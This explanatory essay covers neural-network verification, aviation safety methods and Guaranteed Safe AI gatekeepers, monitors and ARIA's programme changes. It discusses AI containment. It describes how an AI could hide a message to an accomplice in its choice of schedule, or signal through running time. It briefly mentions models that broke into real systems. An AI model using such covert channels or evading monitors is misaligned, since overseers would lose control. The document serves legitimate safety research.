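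A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, has drafted a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a volume of supporting information and a separate study of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027. Aviation therefore still lacks a complete set of rules for learned components in late 2026.

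### The collision-avoidance networks

Aviation also provided one of the best-known subjects for proofs about neural networks. The ACAS Xu system tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

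Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system picks the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never chooses "clear of conflict". A proof of this covers every combination of inputs in those ranges.

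Each neuron in the networks passes on its input if it is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). If the state of every neuron were known, the network would reduce to linear formulas, but a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible on/off patterns. Reluplex considered a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. The same paper proved that such problems are NP-complete.

Newer tools start by calculating limits on what the network can output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

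y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

The simplest method calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so it concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. It cannot prove that z is always below 3, although this is true. A better method tracks how each quantity depends on the original inputs. It finds that z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, so it can prove that z is always below 3.

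The exact formula soon becomes unmanageable when neurons switch on and off, so the tools enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines. If the resulting limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Because the number of cases can grow exponentially, tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. They never prove a false property, but they sometimes can't decide whether a property holds.

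### How far the proofs have scaled

An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 8 teams worked on 16 main sets of problems. By the following year there were 11 teams and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are some of the 2026 results:

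| Networks | Weights in each | What the tool had to check | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same label for everything in a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same label after small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
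| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same label after very small changes to an image | 200 of 200 (next best: 123) |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so a network broke its rule in about a quarter of the checks, which is useful to know before installing it.

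The number of weights alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to analyse. The transformers are tiny but harder to analyse than VGGNet-16, because their parts interact in more complicated ways. Large language models are also transformers, but the makers of these small ones simplified them to make verification easier.

Eight of the 13 tools also made at least one error on the main problems, either giving a wrong answer or claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error. Vibecheck, which came second and which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, made none. The tool that settled all 200 transformer problems made ten on other sets. The transformer set would rarely expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. These programs are large and, unlike Lean, have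 no small kernel to check their results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each positive answer.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the memory of a single graphics processor often limits the size of network a tool can handle. They reduced peak memory demand by up to 39% on some networks by dividing the weights between two processors.

A harder problem with language models is describing their inputs. ACAS Xu takes five numbers with known limits, but a prompt can be any text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that examines the weights could do better, but it needs a compact description of which prompts the proof should cover.

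One of the sentence classifiers identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools check that every point near a known question in a 30-dimensional space gets the same label. However, the proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that converts each sentence into those 30 numbers, and that model could map a new wording of the question to a point outside the checked region.

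The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time, so they don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft fly and how they respond to a series of instructions. Engineers can write such a model for two aircraft, which is why proponents of quantitative guarantees for AI find examples like this encouraging.

### Applying aviation's methods to general AI

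Hazard assessment carries over well to AI. Before training or releasing a system, a developer can list the ways it could cause serious harm, rate each one, and use the ratings to decide how much evidence to require. The 737 MAX case is a reason to repeat the assessment whenever the system is given more power. Giving a chatbot control of a web browser is much like Boeing's decision to let MCAS move the tail further. The list will have more gaps than an aircraft's, though, because a general AI system has no fixed set of tasks, whereas a thrust reverser has one task and only a few ways of failing at it.

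AI developers can adopt independent review too, and they have as much commercial reason as Boeing to underrate hazards. Review is harder to keep independent when the reviewers need AI to do their work. METR's investigation of the OpenAI break-in relied heavily on one of the models it was investigating, which would be a serious conflict of interest in aviation.

Accident investigation may be even easier for AI than for aircraft, because investigators don't have to recover a flight recorder from the seabed if the developer has kept its logs, as Anthropic had when its models broke into real systems. But society has to survive the accident to learn from it, so investigation suits the period before any system could do irreparable damage. Someone also has to act on the findings, and the FAA acted too slowly in 2018.

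An airliner's approval depends on a bounded operating domain of certain speeds, altitudes, weights and weather, and pilots train to stay within those limits. A neural network that finds runways can have a similar domain. But users can ask a general assistant anything, and an agent on the internet meets situations that nobody listed in advance. A developer could use much more of aviation's method by restricting an AI system to a narrow task, but would give up the generality that makes these systems valuable.

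AI also lacks decades of accident data from similar machines. Littlewood and Strigini write that a new product deserves more confidence if it makes only small changes to a trusted design, but they warn that past results count only when the new product closely resembles the old ones. Airliners change slowly enough to meet that condition, and a lesson from one crash usually applies to the next model. AI companies release models with new abilities several times a year. The joint committee on machine learning started work a year before OpenAI released GPT-3. Its study of reinforcement learning, which developers now use on most leading models, is not due until 2027.

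## Provable-safety programmes for AI

Aviation still has no complete rules for neural networks, largely because engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking the effects of an AI's actions rather than the network itself. The AI could act only when a proof or other quantitative guarantee showed that the consequences would be acceptable. They call this approach Guaranteed Safe AI and count Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal as one version of it. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme to test the idea, but the programme has since changed direction.

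### A gatekeeper for a warehouse

A Guaranteed Safe AI system surrounds the AI with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Suppose an AI controls the heating and cooling of a warehouse where medicines must stay between 15 and 25 °C. Let x be the number of degrees above 20, so the specification is that x stays between −5 and 5. Left alone, the warehouse loses half of its deviation from 20 °C each hour. The engineers' world model gives the deviation an hour later as

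x′ = x/2 + u + w

Here u is the change the AI orders, and w is the effect of the weather and open doors. The engineers can't predict w, but they believe it always lies between −1 and 1.

Every hour the AI proposes a value of u. A small program, the gatekeeper, accepts it only if x/2 + u lies between −4 and 4. Since w can add or remove at most one degree, x′ must then lie between −5 and 5. If the gatekeeper rejects a proposal, it sets u to zero, which is safe because x/2 always lies between −2.5 and 2.5. So if the warehouse starts within its limits, it is within them at every later hour, by the same kind of induction as in the sorting proof.

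At 22 °C, for example, the gatekeeper would accept an order for two more degrees, because 1 + 2 = 3. It would reject an order for 3.5, because a warm hour could then take the warehouse to 25.5 °C.

The proof holds for any AI that makes the proposals, even a hostile one, and nobody has to understand the AI's weights. But it covers only the temperature, so an AI that ran up an enormous electricity bill would still meet the specification.

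Under Knightian uncertainty, a variable has a range of possible values but no probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of uncertainty alongside ordinary probabilities. They suggest treating human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted it accurately would itself need general intelligence.

To provide the guarantee, a verifier might prove that the system never breaks the specification, or only that the chance of a breach is below some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate that would become correct with enough computing time, though a calculation that stops early may miss a way of failing. They add that society should decide how much risk the specification permits, ideally through public deliberation.

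They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that people test (2) or that experts fully audit (3) | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics (4), or a specification that must hold in every possible world (5) |
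| Safety specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or written principles that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with some terms learned by a network (4), or AI-written rules that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or various kinds of testing (1–5) | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever (6–7) | A search with a known limit on what it has missed (8), a sound bound or proof (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

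Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof about insertion sort would reach level 9. Its world model would be at level 5, because the proof holds whatever the surroundings are like. Most chatbots are near the bottom of all three scales. However, a high level can be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues expect deriving a world model from physics to take immense computation.

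### Borrowing from safety engineering

Much of this approach comes from industries that already manage dangerous machines. In some of them, a developer who claims a low accident rate must list every assumption behind the claim, so that the regulator can challenge it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI above some threshold of risk, with the burden of proof on the developer. Society could then set limits on how often accidents of a given size may happen.

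They also borrow fault trees, backup systems and the operational design domain. In their example of a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of rules, and the world model covers a stated range of roads, weather and traffic. Monitors check whether the car is still within that range. If it isn't, a simpler backup system with a shorter list of rules takes over.

When ARIA launched its programme, it said it wanted quantitative guarantees for AI like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Aviation has no such guarantees for its own software, so the comparison supports holding AI to high standards but is not a precedent for proving that complex software meets them.

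### How the new programmes differ from MIRI's

MIRI also hoped for proofs, but its 2013 post suggested that Yudkowsky probably had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world. In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why it should be expected to solve it.

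Guaranteed Safe AI still needs the problem to be stated as a specification, but it checks what the system does instead of relying on an understanding of the system. In the warehouse example, MIRI's researchers would have wanted to know why the AI chooses the temperatures it does and whether a smarter successor would choose them for the same reasons, but the gatekeeper works without an answer to either question.

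Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out of their agenda, mainly because many other people were working on it. The newer programmes make it central.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who now directs ARIA's programme, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach does not try to solve "agent foundations", MIRI's line of research, or to change what an advanced AI wants. It is meant to contain an AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Yudkowsky wanted a design that would be safe even if the AI suddenly became all-powerful. The newer programmes dropped that requirement, which left a problem that engineers can start working on.

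Dalrymple and colleagues kept MIRI's view that tests are weak evidence about a system that may behave differently outside them, and that a powerful optimiser will exploit whatever its objective leaves out. They also avoid one of the faults in Yudkowsky's cauldron example by requiring specifications that can be completely satisfied, so that the AI gains nothing by pushing further. Their sources on Knightian uncertainty include Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has worked with MIRI.

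The paper says little about this connection. It cites Yudkowsky among people who warned about advanced AI, and a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on systems that accept correction. Its related-work survey covers learning theory, software verification and safety engineering, but not MIRI's programme. Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, with an earlier scheme that separated specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Schneier for the term "security mindset", though Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky, among others, for discussions. The omission is partly fair, since most of the new programmes' methods come from verification and control engineering.

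### Can anyone write the world model?

The warehouse proof depends on the claim that weather and doors never change the temperature by more than a degree in an hour. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody can make reliable claims of this kind about the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules.

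Even successful verification covers only some of what can go wrong. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

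Biology is much harder to model. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

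Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that shows how a model can be misleading even in simple engineering. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found one that used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An engineer modelling the circuit would probably have left out radio waves, and a proof based on that model could not have predicted the result.

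Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. A sound model allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. The warehouse engineers don't need to forecast the weather as long as their range for w is wide enough.

Ammann applies this to viruses. A verifier could check each protein in a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in, without simulating a body. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

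Proving that a virus cannot infect human cells is a much better plan than simulating 36 trillion cells, but it doesn't prove that the virus is harmless. A virus that infects only bacteria carries the gene for diphtheria toxin, so a correct proof that it can't enter human cells would miss the disease. Soundness is also a claim about the world. Engineers can widen the range of a quantity they have thought of, but this doesn't account for something they have forgotten, such as radio waves.

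In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro gives a different answer about DNA. He says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser to refuse everything else. They never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. Engineers could verify this synthesiser without a model of the human body. But it could make only what the board had already approved, whereas *Provably safe systems* also called for design programs that prove new molecules safe.

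Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, the AI needs to predict only the effects of the plan it has chosen, while the verifier has to cover every plan that might do harm. The AI's own world model may also be as hard to read as its weights.

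They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, answers that this only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Writing the assumptions down does help, for the reasons Coral gave about safety stories. It makes bad assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't correct them.

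### A billionth inside one per cent

The effect of a doubtful world model is easy to calculate. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 10^−9. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the proof gives no protection. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The total bound is about 1%, ten million times weaker than the bound in the proof. Tightening the proof's bound to 10^−12 would not visibly change the total, while halving the doubt about the model would halve it.

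This is a limit on what the developer can claim. The real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to disaster. But to claim 10^−9 overall, the developer would need at least that much confidence that the model is right, or independent evidence that its errors are harmless. Littlewood and Strigini showed how hard it is to gain such confidence from observation. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* applies similar reasoning to proofs, which mathematicians sometimes get wrong.

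Dalrymple and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning, and want doubts about the model to count in the guarantee. They give a formula for a system that acts in steps. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, that probability is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. They therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

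Dickson accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann rejects this, and the paper does allow weaker guarantees. But "guaranteed" is a strong word when the best justified bound on a system's failure rate might be 1%. One commenter who works on the approach called the name a misnomer.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor can catch some errors in the model while the system runs. If the warehouse is at 22 °C and the AI orders two degrees of warming, the model predicts a temperature between 22 and 24 °C an hour later. A reading of 24.5 °C would reveal the error before the medicines are in danger, and the monitor could hand control to a backup. But if someone leaves a loading door open on a hot day and the next reading is 26 °C, the warning comes too late. In the calculation above, a monitor that caught nine out of ten model failures in time would cut the total bound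 from 1% to about 0.1%.

Ammann describes a design, known as the black-box simplex architecture, in which a capable AI runs the system while a simple, trusted controller is on standby. The verifier only has to show that the trusted controller could still recover after the next step or two, not that everything the AI might do is safe.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop if its emergency brakes slow it by 8 metres a second every second. At a steady speed, it travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that checks two such steps ahead must take over by the time an obstacle is 29 metres away. The monitor doesn't need a model of how the AI drives, but it does need accurate information about how well the brakes work. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres a second every second, stopping would take 100 metres.

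The design also requires a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, but Mars Polar Lander could not pause its descent. A backup controller can do little once an AI has persuaded an official to do something dangerous or has published instructions for a weapon.

Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This argument treats any guarantee as absolute. Someone with a proof about a model of a system has good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong.

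### Specifying harm without losing usefulness

Dalrymple and colleagues use chatbots to show why harm is hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the rule "never give harmful advice" needs a very detailed world model. The rule "never give advice that you believe to be harmful" doesn't need such a model, but it requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Developers could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, but that measure may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises against it.

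Their answer is to specify safety for a whole system where possible. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but engineers can define what it means for a car to hit something. Ammann says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. She expects it to suit electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic effects don't dominate.

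Even a narrow task can give an AI room to misbehave. Suppose an AI plans deliveries and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. By choosing one of them, it can send a hidden 10-bit message to an accomplice, since 2^10 = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that it might still signal through its running time or energy use. Uniqueness is also hard to prove. People can ask for the cheapest schedule, but proving that no cheaper one exists is often much harder than finding a good one.

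Conservative models have a drawback too, because they leave the AI fewer acceptable actions. If the warehouse engineers allow for w between −3 and 3, the gatekeeper must keep x/2 + u between −2 and 2, which halves the AI's range of choices. If they allow for 5 degrees either way, the gatekeeper can accept only one value of u each hour, and if they allow for more than that, it can accept none.

Developers have to want the safer product, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they will, because conventional software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using the unverified systems. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the paper but did not co-author it, also sees a mismatch in proponents' arguments. They cite narrow, well-understood areas when asked whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI when asked why it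 matters. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover.

Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that secure power grids and computers would limit the damage from any rogue AI. This is a good reason to fund the work, but its purpose would then be to protect people from an AI, since securing a power grid provides no assurance about the AI itself.

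### ARIA's programme changes course

Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document written for ARIA, proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA based a programme on this idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's launch in April 2024. The central idea was a gatekeeper, an AI that would assess the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits.

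The programme had three parts. The first would build languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The third would apply gatekeepers to real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

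In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had for a year improved faster than he expected. He now thought that most of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Google DeepMind's work on Signal has since supported his prediction about abilities, at least for writing proofs.

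ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. The programme had meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

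The new plan appeared in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change:

- AI had progressed faster than the original plan assumed, so ARIA moved the £18 million to its tools for modelling and proof.
- Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The change neither confirms nor answers Dickson's objection. Neither reason for it was that world models had failed, and ARIA gave up the larger physical demonstrations that would have tested the objection. Some first-round projects continued. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA reports that the team is working with industrial partners, but not that a gatekeeper is in use.

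Cybersecurity comes first in the new plan. The world model is much easier to write there, because a program interacts largely with other programs and with messages whose format engineers know. HACMS had also shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, and Kathleen Fisher, who helped to run it, is now ARIA's chief executive. In 2025, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

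There are few results so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme invited teams to build verified security components, and others to attack them, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. It had not named the winners by December, when a further call for builders was open. Teams funded under that call will work in eight-week cycles, and a central group of attackers will test each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

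The original gatekeeper was meant to decide whether an AI could safely act, while the new tools are mostly meant to show that a program is correct, a task with a far better record of success. They also need AI to do much of the work. In her plan, Ammann assumes that people can use AI agents for this without trusting them blindly, but she accepts that how much they can contribute depends on how well aligned they are. One of her open questions is whether the best models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
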